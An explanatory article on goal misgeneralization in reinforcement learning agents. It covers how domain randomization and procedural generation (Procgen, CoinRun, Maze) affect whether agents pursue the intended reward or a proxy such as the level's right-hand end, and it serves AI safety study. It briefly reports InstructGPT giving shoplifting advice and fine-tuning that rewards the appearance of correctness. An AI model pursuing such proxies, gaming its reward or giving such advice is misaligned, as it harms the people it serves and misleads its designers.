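# Domain randomization and procedural generation against proxy goals

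## Intended goals, proxy goals and the training distribution

Domain randomization and procedural generation vary the environments in which an artificial agent trains. Engineers mostly use them to help agents cope with unfamiliar situations. The variation is also relevant to AI safety, because an agent can learn to pursue the wrong goal skillfully if something irrelevant always accompanied the reward during training. Suppose a simulated mouse earns reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is always in the top-left corner. A mouse that learns to go to the corner earns as much reward as one that learns to go to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere in some of the mazes, the mouse that goes to the cheese earns more.

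### Reinforcement learning and levels

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. An episode is a series of steps from a starting state to an end point, such as reaching the goal, dying, or running out of time. The agent chooses actions using a policy, usually a neural network, which training adjusts to increase the return, the total reward over an episode. Many agents in this literature combine an actor, which is the policy, with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation. The actor learns from the critic's estimates.

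*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a typical small set-up. The agent sees an image of an 8 × 8 maze containing one goal object, such as a red cross. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the object, which ends the episode, and −0.1 for every other step. Episodes also end after 200 steps, and each one uses a new maze.

Each such maze is a level, one concrete instance of an environment. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a level by its context: the random seed, identifier or list of parameters that fixes everything about the level except the available actions, and that stays constant through an episode. The properties that a designer can set or vary (goal position, texture, friction) are factors. Designers rarely write out a list of levels.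 They choose a distribution, and training samples from it. In the notation of Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a policy π has this expected return under a reward function R and a level distribution Λ:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\Big]$$

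Here θ is a level, s and a are the states and actions at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes early reward count for more than late reward. A kind of level that turns up once in ten thousand episodes adds almost nothing to the outer average, so training puts almost no pressure on what the policy does on such levels.

### Intended and proxy goals

The intended goal is what the designer wants the agent to pursue and what the reward function rewards. A proxy goal is a different goal that earns nearly the same reward in training but leads to different behavior elsewhere. For example, "go to the corner" is a proxy for "go to the cheese" if the cheese is in the corner during training. The corner is then a cue, which is an observable feature that predicts reward in training, whether or not it is related to the intended goal.

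Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a situation unlike training competently pursues a proxy goal and earns low reward under the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, an agent was trained on levels where a coin always lay at the end, and when the coin was moved, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. In a capability failure, which is more familiar, the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal in the new situation.

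Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in a single agent. The agent earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, and in training an expert partner often shows it the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the bot around the obstacles and was repeatedly penalised, even though it could observe its past rewards. It scored far worse than a policy that moves at random. The agent's skill made the outcome worse, which is the main reason to distinguish the two failures.

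Langosco and colleagues define "competent" by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. They write p_agt(τ) for the probability of τ averaged over agents that pursue various reward functions, and p_dev(τ) for its probability averaged over "devices", policies that optimize nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralization then means low test reward together with p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), on average over the policy's trajectories. They tested this definition in a small gridworld where every accessible square was a candidate goal. A policy that walked to the goal's old location was classified as an agent with probability 0.9999. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got lost when its starting point moved. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.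 Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be able to pursue the intended goal in the new situation, in the sense that a little further tuning would get it to do so. Otherwise they count the case as a capability failure.

In these definitions, a "goal" is a pattern in behaviour, not necessarily something represented inside the network. In toy mazes, the pattern seems steady enough to justify the word. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to seek one object, or two objects in successive stages, and then tested them in mazes containing pairs of objects, a choice the agents had never faced in training. For about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object was enough to predict which of the two an agent would reach more often.

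### Why a correct reward function does not settle the matter

A designer can also write a reward function that rewards unwanted behavior, which the agent then produces. This is called reward misspecification, or specification gaming, and the agent's score usually distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization. An agent that games a faulty reward scores highly on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal, as Langosco and colleagues point out, scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two by the feedback, which is incorrect in specification gaming but underspecified in goal misgeneralization, so several goals fit all the feedback the agent received.

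Proxy goals are harder to distinguish from faulty rewards when people supply the reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its fine-tuning contained few harmful questions, so that "be informative" and "be informative unless that does harm" earned about the same reward. But the human raters had instructions to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness and may have preferred the shoplifting tips, in which case the reward was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures in language model agents, still draws the same distinction, though the danger it goes on to describe, fine-tuning that rewards the appearance of correctness, is an example of a faulty reward.

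Randomization can help only if the reward function is correct in the added environments, such as mazes with the cheese in unusual places. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume this and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly such corner cases.

### When an agent can learn the proxy

Langosco and colleagues propose two preconditions for goal misgeneralization:

1. The training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Without that variety, agents tend to memorize action sequences that fall apart when anything changes, and the result is capability failure.
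2. Some proxy correlates with the intended goal in training and stops doing so, or correlates much less, in the later situation.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* treats varied training and the presence of a proxy as necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. It considers both easy to meet, since almost every real task calls for varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Because variety is part of what makes goal misgeneralization possible, "train on more varied levels" is too vague a prescription. The levels need to vary in how the proxy cue relates to the reward.

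Even when both conditions hold, the agent may not learn the proxy. That depends on which goal is easier to learn, and Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why it may be the proxy. First, the proxy may rely on features that are simpler, or that the network's architecture and training algorithm favour for some other reason. Second, it may give a denser signal. For example, an agent rewarded only for opening chests comes across keys more often than it opens chests, and collecting keys works well enough as a goal while keys are scarce. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced humans who care about food and love.

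The density argument is fairly intuitive, but "simpler features" is harder to use as a prediction. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went by colour and took the gem 89% of the time. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents tended to choose by shape more than by colour. Both groups trained agents from pixels in mazes, yet a designer trying to predict which feature an agent would follow would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two experiments.

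### The cells that training leaves empty

The remedy is easiest to see in a table that classifies each square of the maze by whether it is the top-left corner (the cue) and whether it contains the cheese (the reward).

| | Reward present | Reward absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Cue present** | Corner with cheese: in every training level | Corner without cheese: never in ordinary training |
| **Cue absent** | Cheese somewhere else: never in ordinary training | Other square without cheese: in every training level |

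When the cheese is always in the corner, the corner predicts it perfectly, because training never includes cheese outside the corner or a corner without cheese. The randomization that matters for proxy goals adds these two missing cases. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of N squares, its probability is 1/N on every square, including the corner. The corner then no longer helps predict where the cheese is, and only the sight of the cheese still predicts reward.

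Moving the cheese out of the corner fills both gaps at once, because the agent then sees an empty corner and cheese in another square. Adding mazes with no cheese would fill only the first gap and would do little to correct the agent's policy. No agent can earn reward in such a maze, so one that heads for the corner does no worse than any other. The useful levels, called distinguishing levels, are those in which pursuing the proxy reduces the agent's reward.

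The situation missing from training need not involve position. Shah and colleagues built a gridworld in which an agent gains a point for each apple, loses one when a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes hardly ever saw the world without monsters. Over 200 steps, they destroyed the monsters and kept collecting shields, which were now useless, at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen monster-free stretches, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps. The short episodes did contain evidence against the proxy, because the agents ate some apples and never earned anything for a shield, but a situation can appear too rarely in training to matter.

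Training can miss combinations of factors when the factors don't vary independently. Kirk and colleagues imagine a simulator in which friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies over the same range while friction stays at 1. The agent sees every value of each factor but never low friction and low gravity together, and checking each factor's range separately would not reveal the gap.

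### Domain randomization and procedural generation

Domain randomization means training on environments whose factors take random values from a fixed distribution. The idea comes from robotics. Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained an object detector on simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, 2017). Object colours were also random, so the detector could identify the target only by its size and shape.

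Procedural generation means using an algorithm to produce levels from random seeds instead of designing them by hand. It was used in video games first. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (Risi and Togelius, 2019) describes early examples such as *Rogue* (1980), which built new dungeons for every game, and *Elite* (1984), which fitted thousands of planets into 64 kilobytes of memory by rebuilding each star system from a seed. For research on agents, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games whose generators control the layout, the graphics, and where and when objects and enemies appear.

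Domain randomization and procedural generation overlap, and the literature does not agree on which contains the other. Risi and Togelius call domain randomization a simple form of procedural generation. Kirk and colleagues say procedural generation can count as a form of domain randomization. Drawing a random friction coefficient for each episode is domain randomization with hardly any procedural generation. Running a dungeon generator once and using its output for all of training is procedural generation without domain randomization. Generating a new maze for every episode is both.

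The designer's control over the factors of variation is especially important for proxy goals. Kirk and colleagues distinguish generators that accept only a seed from environments that let the researcher set the factors directly. With only a seed, the designer can choose how many levels to train on and little else, and cannot easily find out which cues vary and which stay constant. They recommend combining the two approaches, using a generator for variety and controlling the important factors directly. The agents that ran past the coin had trained in a Procgen game with endlessly varied obstacles and layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end.

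## Procedurally generated game benchmarks and what level variety teaches

Researchers began using level generators because their agents were memorizing levels. Training on enough generated levels mostly solved this problem. But an agent can still learn the wrong goal, because every generator has rules that hold in all the levels it produces.

### How a generator builds a level

Maze, the Procgen game behind the cheese example, shows the usual steps:

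1. The program takes a seed, which is just a number, and uses it to start a stream of random numbers. All later choices draw on that stream, so the same seed always produces the same level, and a list of seeds serves as a list of levels.
2. It lays out the maze, which can be anything from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25, with Kruskal's algorithm. Walls initially separate all the cells. The algorithm goes through these walls in random order and removes a wall only if no route yet links the cells on its two sides. At the end, exactly one path joins any two cells, so the mouse can always reach the cheese.
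3. It places the objects. The cheese goes to a random spot. Procgen's generators usually choose evenly among the valid locations, sometimes with extra constraints for a particular game.
4. It picks a theme, meaning the background and the images for the objects.

The placement step matters most for proxy goals. In CoinRun, the generator first draws a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number of sections in the level, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The character then starts at the far left and the coin goes at the far right, whatever the seed. The game descriptions in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* reveal similar rules elsewhere in Procgen:

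| Game | What differs between levels | What every level shares | What an agent could pursue instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Platforms, crates, obstacles | The coin is at the far right | The right-hand end |
| Ninja | Platforms, bombs | The mushroom is at the end | The end of the level |
| Climber | Platforms, monsters, most of the stars | The final platform has a star | The final platform |
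| Jumper | Terrain, spikes | An on-screen compass points to the carrot | Wherever the compass points |
| Maze | Walls, size, position of the cheese | There is one piece of cheese | No fixed place would work |

The alternative goals for Ninja, Climber and Jumper are only possibilities that follow from the rules. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the one for CoinRun.

Generators can also correlate factors without fixing either of them. Leaper, a game about crossing roads and rivers, varies the numbers of road and water lanes, but the two are positively correlated, so wide roads tend to come with wide rivers. Users can do little to change such rules from outside the generator. The Procgen options listed by EnvPool, a library for running many environments quickly, include the first seed, the number of levels, the difficulty and several settings for the graphics.

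### CoinRun and memorized levels

Before CoinRun, researchers commonly tested game-playing agents on the same levels they had trained on. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, the post that announced CoinRun, compares this to testing an image classifier on its training set. A high score could mean the agent had learned to play the game or had only learned which buttons to press on those levels.

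Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed CoinRun to distinguish the two. The only reward is for collecting the coin, and touching an obstacle kills the character. They trained agents on nine sets of levels, from 100 levels to an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each, and then tested them on new levels from the same generator. They repeated everything five times with fresh training sets. They also compared two image-processing networks, a simple one with three convolutional layers (Nature-CNN) and a deeper one (IMPALA-CNN). These are the percentages of levels that the agents solved:

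| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
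| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks were almost perfect on those levels but failed a third of new ones. The gap shrank steadily as the number of training levels grew. It had nearly closed by 4,000 levels for the deeper network, but the simple one still did slightly worse on new levels after training on 16,000. With an unlimited supply of levels, an agent played about 2 million of them once each. A run of similar length on 100 levels would repeat each one about 20,000 times, giving the agent plenty of opportunity to memorize them.

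The number of levels needed depends heavily on the game. Cobbe and colleagues also built RandomMazes, in which the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it. After training on 16,000 mazes, agents solved 99% of those mazes but 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes.

Using 500 CoinRun levels, Cobbe and colleagues also tried several standard ways of discouraging memorization, such as penalizing large network weights and covering parts of the screen with randomly coloured rectangles. All of them improved results on new levels, but none changed where the coin was placed. Making the agent's actions more random helped most, although those runs lasted twice as long as the standard ones.

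### Procgen

CoinRun was a single game, so its lessons might not have applied to others. Procgen repeated the experiment in 16 games, training agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. The agents learned by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) put the minimum for any real generalization at 500 to 1,000 levels.

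The Procgen team recommends training on 500 levels and testing on the generator's full distribution. For the easy versions of the games, it recommends training on 200 levels for 25 million steps. The team chose 500 because agents are just beginning to generalize at that point, which leaves room for better methods to show an improvement.

A further experiment shows how misleading a training score can be. Agents played a fixed sequence of levels, starting from the first level in every episode and advancing whenever they finished one, much as in a classic arcade game. They became competent at the early levels in most games. When the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, which was a failure of capability.

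Variety can also make the training levels easier to learn. In many Procgen games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels raised the score on the training levels as well as on new ones. The Procgen team attributes this to an implicit curriculum, in which agents learn skills on easier levels that the harder ones require. Consistent with this explanation, when the team trained agents on one hand-picked hard level in each of eight games, the agents earned no reward in 200 million steps.

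Scores in these games need a baseline, because an agent that has learned very little can still earn some reward. The Procgen team measured this by training policies with the screen blanked out. In CoinRun, such a policy earned 5 out of 10, so it reached the coin in about half the levels without seeing anything. By comparison, the 67% success rate after training on 100 levels of an earlier, slightly different version of CoinRun looks rather unimpressive. However, a high blind score doesn't by itself show that the goal's position follows a rule. Blind policies earned 4 out of 10 in Maze, where the cheese's position varies between levels, perhaps because an agent can stumble on the cheese in a small maze.

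### The blind spot of same-generator tests

Write Λ for the distribution of levels that a generator can produce and Λₙ for a training set of n levels drawn from it. With V^R as the expected return under the intended reward, the gap that CoinRun and Procgen measure is

$$G_n(\pi)=V^R(\pi;\Lambda_n)-V^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Two equally skilled CoinRun policies, one that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end, earn the same return on every level in Λ because the coin is always at the right-hand end. A policy with the wrong goal can therefore get a perfect score on levels it has never seen. The two policies have equal training scores, test scores and generalization gaps, whether the training set has 100 levels or includes all 2³² seeds (roughly four billion) that CoinRun accepts.

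Level variety removes only the cues that change from level to level. An agent trained on thousands of levels can't rely on "jump just after the second crate", which works on one level and fails on the next, so it has to learn to jump when there is a gap. But "go right" works on every level, so training on more levels reinforces it.

Langosco and colleagues saw agents trained on varied levels run past the coin, and wrote that "this diversity alone is insufficient" to prevent goal misgeneralization. They pointed out that the Procgen studies draw training and test levels from the same distribution, so they modified the games to make the two differ. For CoinRun, they had to add random coin positions, which the original generator never produces. In Maze, the original generator already moved the cheese, so they had to fix it in a corner before an agent would learn to prefer the corner.

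Cobbe and colleagues, who designed CoinRun, also made a variant called CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered at random over the platforms. An agent that only ran to the end would miss most of them, so the variant protects against that proxy goal. This protection seems to have been incidental, because they introduced the variant as a harder test of exploration and memory. They reported overfitting there as well. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones.

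### Newer benchmarks

Newer benchmarks often test agents on levels that the training generator would not have produced, but mostly to measure skill. US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark*, an extension of Procgen, lets researchers withhold some character images, backgrounds or platform difficulties during training and introduce them at test time. For instance, an agent can train on the easier platforms and be tested on the hardest ones. Researchers can't withhold goal positions in the same way.

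*Kinetix* (2024) trained an agent on billions of steps of randomly generated 2D physics puzzles, then tested it on puzzles designed by people. The puzzles combine shapes, joints, motors and thrusters in very different ways, from walking robots to pinball. According to *DeepPHY* (2025), a benchmark that reuses them for vision-language models, the objective is always to make the green block touch the blue block while avoiding the red one. Human-designed puzzles may well break some pattern in the randomly generated ones, but only by accident. If the agent then fails, its success rate can't show whether it lacked the skill or was pursuing a different goal.

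*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of appearance. Its platform game has 93 adjustable parameters and runs at up to 33 million steps per second on one graphics processor. The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test settings. The two settings in each pair differ in one visual parameter, such as the background or the lighting, and share the same physics and rewards. Because the reward is mainly for moving forward, an agent that heads right is pursuing the intended goal, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent prefers the right-hand end to some other object.

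KAGE-Bench shows why a single score is not enough. When Cherepanov and colleagues applied image filters such as a hue change, the agents travelled only 12% less far on average, but their completion rate fell from 83% to 11%. A policy that ignores the screen and always presses right and jump finishes 59% of the time, so the agents had lost skill, even though they kept moving in the right direction.

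Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in *JAXtari*, the most recent and most flexible of the newer tools, so that researchers can edit the rules, objects and graphics in a few lines of code. They argue that procedural benchmarks, including Procgen and newer ones such as Craftax and XLand-MiniGrid, do not isolate which assumptions an agent has learned, and that targeted edits test those assumptions more directly. In Kangaroo, for example, a researcher can move the ladders, which never move in the original. Agents trained on the original versions of 15 games mostly scored lower on edited versions, even when the edits made the game simpler.

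These drops are hard to interpret as evidence about goals. The main measure is the change in score between the original and the edited game, which doesn't separate lost skill from skill directed at the wrong goal. Some edits also change the reward, for example by turning bonuses into penalties. An agent that keeps collecting the former bonuses will lose points, even though it is doing what its training rewarded. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications change the objective and recommend reporting the different kinds of modification separately.

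To test an agent's goals separately from its skill, a researcher needs distinguishing levels and a measure of how well the agent achieves each goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used both. They checked that their agents still performed well on ordinary levels, where the two goals agree, and then measured how well the agents achieved the proxy goal on distinguishing levels. They never used the proxy score in training. In a game where a mouse earns reward by opening chests with keys, they counted the keys in its inventory. The distinguishing levels had at most three reachable chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys had collected some it could not use. The key counts tracked the failures in reward, which suggests that the mouse could still navigate the maze well and was using that skill to collect keys.

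## CoinRun and Maze: how moving the reward changes what agents pursue

The simplest way to test whether an agent relies on a feature shared by every training level is to change that feature. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) did this by moving the coin in CoinRun and the cheese in Maze. Langosco and colleagues published a later version of the paper in 2022, with more measurements and a closer study of what the agents had learned. The researchers also moved the reward during training to see how much variation an agent needs before it pursues the reward itself.

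### Running past the coin

The researchers trained each agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels from the hard version of the game, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The network had no memory and chose each action from the current frame alone. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The test used new levels, with the coin in a random place that the agent could reach.

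The agents generally got the coin only if they happened to run or jump into it on their way to the end of the level. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) also tested a CoinRun agent that another team had trained and published. It ran past the coin too, so the behaviour was not specific to their own training code.

In training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level were the same thing, so no feedback favoured one over the other. Koch and colleagues anticipate the objection that it is therefore unfair to call this a failure, and reply that this ambiguity is what makes the problem hard. The agent can learn which goal the designer meant only from levels where the two goals differ.

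### Random coins in 2% of levels

Langosco and colleagues therefore trained a series of agents with the coin in a random position in a small share of the training levels. They counted two outcomes:

- **Capability failure:** the agent dies or gets stuck, so it reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the agent misses the coin and goes on to the end.

In the 2022 version, they measured capability failure on levels like those in training, and goal misgeneralization on levels with random coins.

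Placing the coin at random in 2% of the 100,000 training levels, or about 2,000 levels, greatly improved goal generalization, and larger shares improved it further. Some agents still ran past coins. The result does not establish 2% as a threshold, because that was the smallest share above zero in the 2022 version of the paper. The 2021 version lists shares of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10%.

The 2021 version measured both outcomes on levels with random coins, which makes its results harder to interpret. In a comment on the post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi pointed out that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels cut goal misgeneralization to about a third but made capability failures more frequent. He guessed that the agents had learned to do something more complicated than going right and were not yet good at it. Another possible explanation is that agents meet more hazards when they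 turn aside for a coin. It is also possible that the agents' goal had not changed. An agent that dies early in a level can't run past the coin, so extra deaths alone would reduce the count of goal misgeneralization. The 2022 version measures capability separately on ordinary levels, which at least shows whether the agents have become worse at the game.

### How often an indifferent agent gets the coin

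CoinRun levels run from left to right, so an agent that heads for the end of the level and ignores the coin will still collect many coins. It misses only those above or below its path.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They trained a standard agent with the coin always at the right-hand end, again on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and tested it on 50,000 new levels with the coin placed at random. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right.

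The trained agent therefore achieved only a small part of the possible improvement over random rightward movement:

$$\frac{0.5913-0.5550}{1-0.5550}\approx 0.08$$

Even this 8% may not mean that the agent was pursuing the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. In one level, it jumped repeatedly against the right-hand wall while the coin was clearly visible behind it. A designer who saw only the 59% success rate could easily conclude that the agent usually went for the coin.

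The success rate also measures improvement only roughly. Armstrong and colleagues were promoting ACE, a proprietary algorithm that proposes two possible goals and lets a person choose between them. Their ACE agent went back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed at the wall, but its overall success rate was 71.70%, less than 13 percentage points above the standard agent's.

Another way to estimate accidental success is to make the coin invisible and measure how often the agent runs past it, which Langosco and colleagues used as their baseline. Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed a visible coin less often than this baseline, which suggests that seeing it had some effect on them. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different agent, it earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The percentages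 from Armstrong and colleagues can't settle the disagreement, because they used a different baseline from Langosco and colleagues, as a member of Langosco's team confirmed to them.

The accidental successes also show how weak the training signal was in the 2% experiment. If an agent that runs to the end misses about 41% of random coins, and only 2% of levels have random coins, then ignoring the coin costs it at most

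$$0.02\times 0.41\approx 0.008$$

coins per episode, or less than one coin in every hundred episodes. The true cost is probably lower, since an agent that wanted the coin would also die in some of those levels. This is a rough estimate, because the 41% comes from a different team's agent. But it suggests that a very small difference in reward can change which goal an agent learns. One likely reason is that the other 98% of levels do not oppose the change. An agent that goes for the coin also succeeds when the coin is at the end.

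### Cheese in a larger corner

Langosco and colleagues had made their Maze agents prefer the top-right corner by always putting the cheese there in training. They then trained separate agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, rather than anywhere in a few mazes, and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents still used location as a proxy for the cheese unless the region was large.

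*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of these agents, trained with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and went to the top-right corner. It reached the cheese less often when the cheese was farther from the corner. The agent had learned to go for cheese in some circumstances, and the corner strongly influenced when it did, so "it wants the corner" is too simple a description.

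If the cheese is equally likely to be on any open square in the 5 × 5 region, it is somewhere other than the exact corner in most mazes. The reward therefore moves in a much larger share of levels than the 2% in CoinRun, yet the agent still often went to the corner.

### Coins in the last fifth of the level

The replication by Shah and colleagues makes the comparison more puzzling, because nearby placements were enough in their version of CoinRun. They set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length, then let the coin drop onto something solid. They trained agents with different ranges of coin positions and tested them on new levels.

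When the coin was always at the end of the level in training, the agent learned to run to the end. When the coin was somewhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere, even far to the left of any position it had seen. In videos on the Shah and colleagues project page, the agent trained with a fixed coin dodges monsters, runs to the end and eventually runs out of time with no reward, while the other agent picks up coins wherever they are. The team chose these videos to illustrate the difference, but it also provides randomly selected ones.

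The replication is some evidence that the benefit does not depend on one training method, because Shah and colleagues used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They averaged the results over 10 training runs and tested each agent in 1,000 episodes. For each run, they kept the version of the agent with the highest average reward in periodic tests during training.

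"The rightmost 20%" sounds like a small amount of variation, but it affects most of the training levels. The coin positions were 10 percentage points apart, so the coin was at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length with equal probability. It was therefore away from the end in about two thirds of levels. More generally, with k equally likely positions including the end, the share of levels with the coin elsewhere is

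$$1-\frac{1}{k}$$

Widening the range therefore moves some coins farther from the end and also increases the share of levels in which the coin is not at the end. The experiment cannot show which of these changes made the difference.

### A few distant placements and many nearby ones

| Experiment | Reward position in training | Levels with the reward away from its usual place | Behaviour when the reward could be anywhere |
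|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | At the end, with a few coins placed at random | 2% | Much less running past the coin, but still some |
| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | Within 5 × 5 squares of the corner | Most | Sometimes to the cheese, often to the corner |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | In the last 20% of the level | About two thirds | Collected coins throughout the level |

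The result clearly depends on more than the share of levels in which the reward moves. Distance from the usual place may matter because different placements rule out different proxy goals. Suppose a mouse goes to the corner area and looks for cheese there. If the cheese is always within the 5 × 5 region, this policy does almost as well as going straight for the cheese. Moving the cheese within the region penalizes a mouse that waits in the exact corner, but it hardly affects one with this slightly broader proxy goal. Placing the cheese on the far side of the maze would penalize both.

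This explanation should also apply to Shah and colleagues' experiment, but their result doesn't fit it. Their agent could have learned to run to the last fifth of the level and start looking for the coin there. That policy would have worked in all of its training levels, but the agent also collected coins placed earlier in the level.

The difference may come from the layout of the games, though this is conjecture. In CoinRun, an agent running right passes close to the coin, so it needs only a short detour to pick it up. In Maze, the routes to the cheese and the corner may separate at a fork far from both. An agent trained with cheese near the corner gets plenty of practice choosing between the two at forks near the corner, but little at forks elsewhere. The view may also matter. CoinRun shows the part of the level around the agent, so a nearby coin looks much the same in the middle of a level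 as near the end. In Maze, the agent sees the whole maze, so cheese in a new place appears in an unfamiliar part of the image.

Koch and colleagues suggested a different reason why agents prefer locations in both games, which is that the actions needed to reach them are simple. The agent only has to keep moving right to reach the end of a CoinRun level, and they thought going to the corner of a maze was simple too. adamShimi objected that finding the way to the corner of a maze is much more complicated than always moving right. He wondered whether an agent would need fewer corrective examples when the proxy was only slightly simpler than the intended goal. But CoinRun seemed to him to be evidence against this, because its proxy is very simple and a few random coins still made a large difference. The later results with larger corner regions also weigh against his idea, although they varied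 distance and not the number of examples. Simplicity also doesn't explain every preference, since another maze agent followed colour instead of shape when both were equally easy to reach.

A cleaner comparison would separately vary the share of levels in which the reward moves and the distance it moves, within one game. For example, researchers could place the cheese at any position in the maze, but only in 2% of mazes, or move the coin in only 2% of levels and keep it within the last fifth of the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later varied the share in a simpler maze game with cheese in the corner, though their agents and training methods also differed from those in the original experiments.

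### What the CoinRun agent learned

The CoinRun agent runs to the end of the level, but several mechanisms inside the network could produce this behaviour. Langosco and colleagues examined the actor and the critic separately and found that they had learned different proxies.

To study the critic, they used 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimate of future reward was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin had no significant effect on it at any stage. They also calculated how much a small change to each pixel would change the estimate, and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. They point out that these calculations alone do not rule out some influence from the coin, so the comparison of images with and without it is stronger evidence.

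When the researchers changed the end wall so that the agent could pass through it, the actor kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. If it had followed the critic's estimates consistently, it would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it, because those estimates were highest just before the agent passed through. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall while the actor had learned to move right, and they call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

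It may be wrong to call "move right" a goal here, because the space beyond the wall did not exist in training. Nothing had corrected the agent's actions there, and it may just have been repeating the action that had worked until then. But the mismatch between actor and critic still matters for anyone who randomizes levels. Placing a coin in the middle of a level provides reward away from the wall, which should help correct the critic. Running right still collects more than half of such coins by accident, so training may do less to change the actor. Langosco and colleagues warn that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values. A test of the critic alone could therefore miss the problem.

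It is less clear whether the agent recognizes the coin at all. jbkjr and Langosco examined the other team's published agent with its developers' tools. In ordinary levels, one internal feature seemed to detect coins. In levels with randomly placed coins, several features responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. Jacob Hilton, who had worked on those tools, pointed out that the agent had trained on the original CoinRun but was tested on the slightly different Procgen version, so the images were less familiar to it than the researchers had realized.

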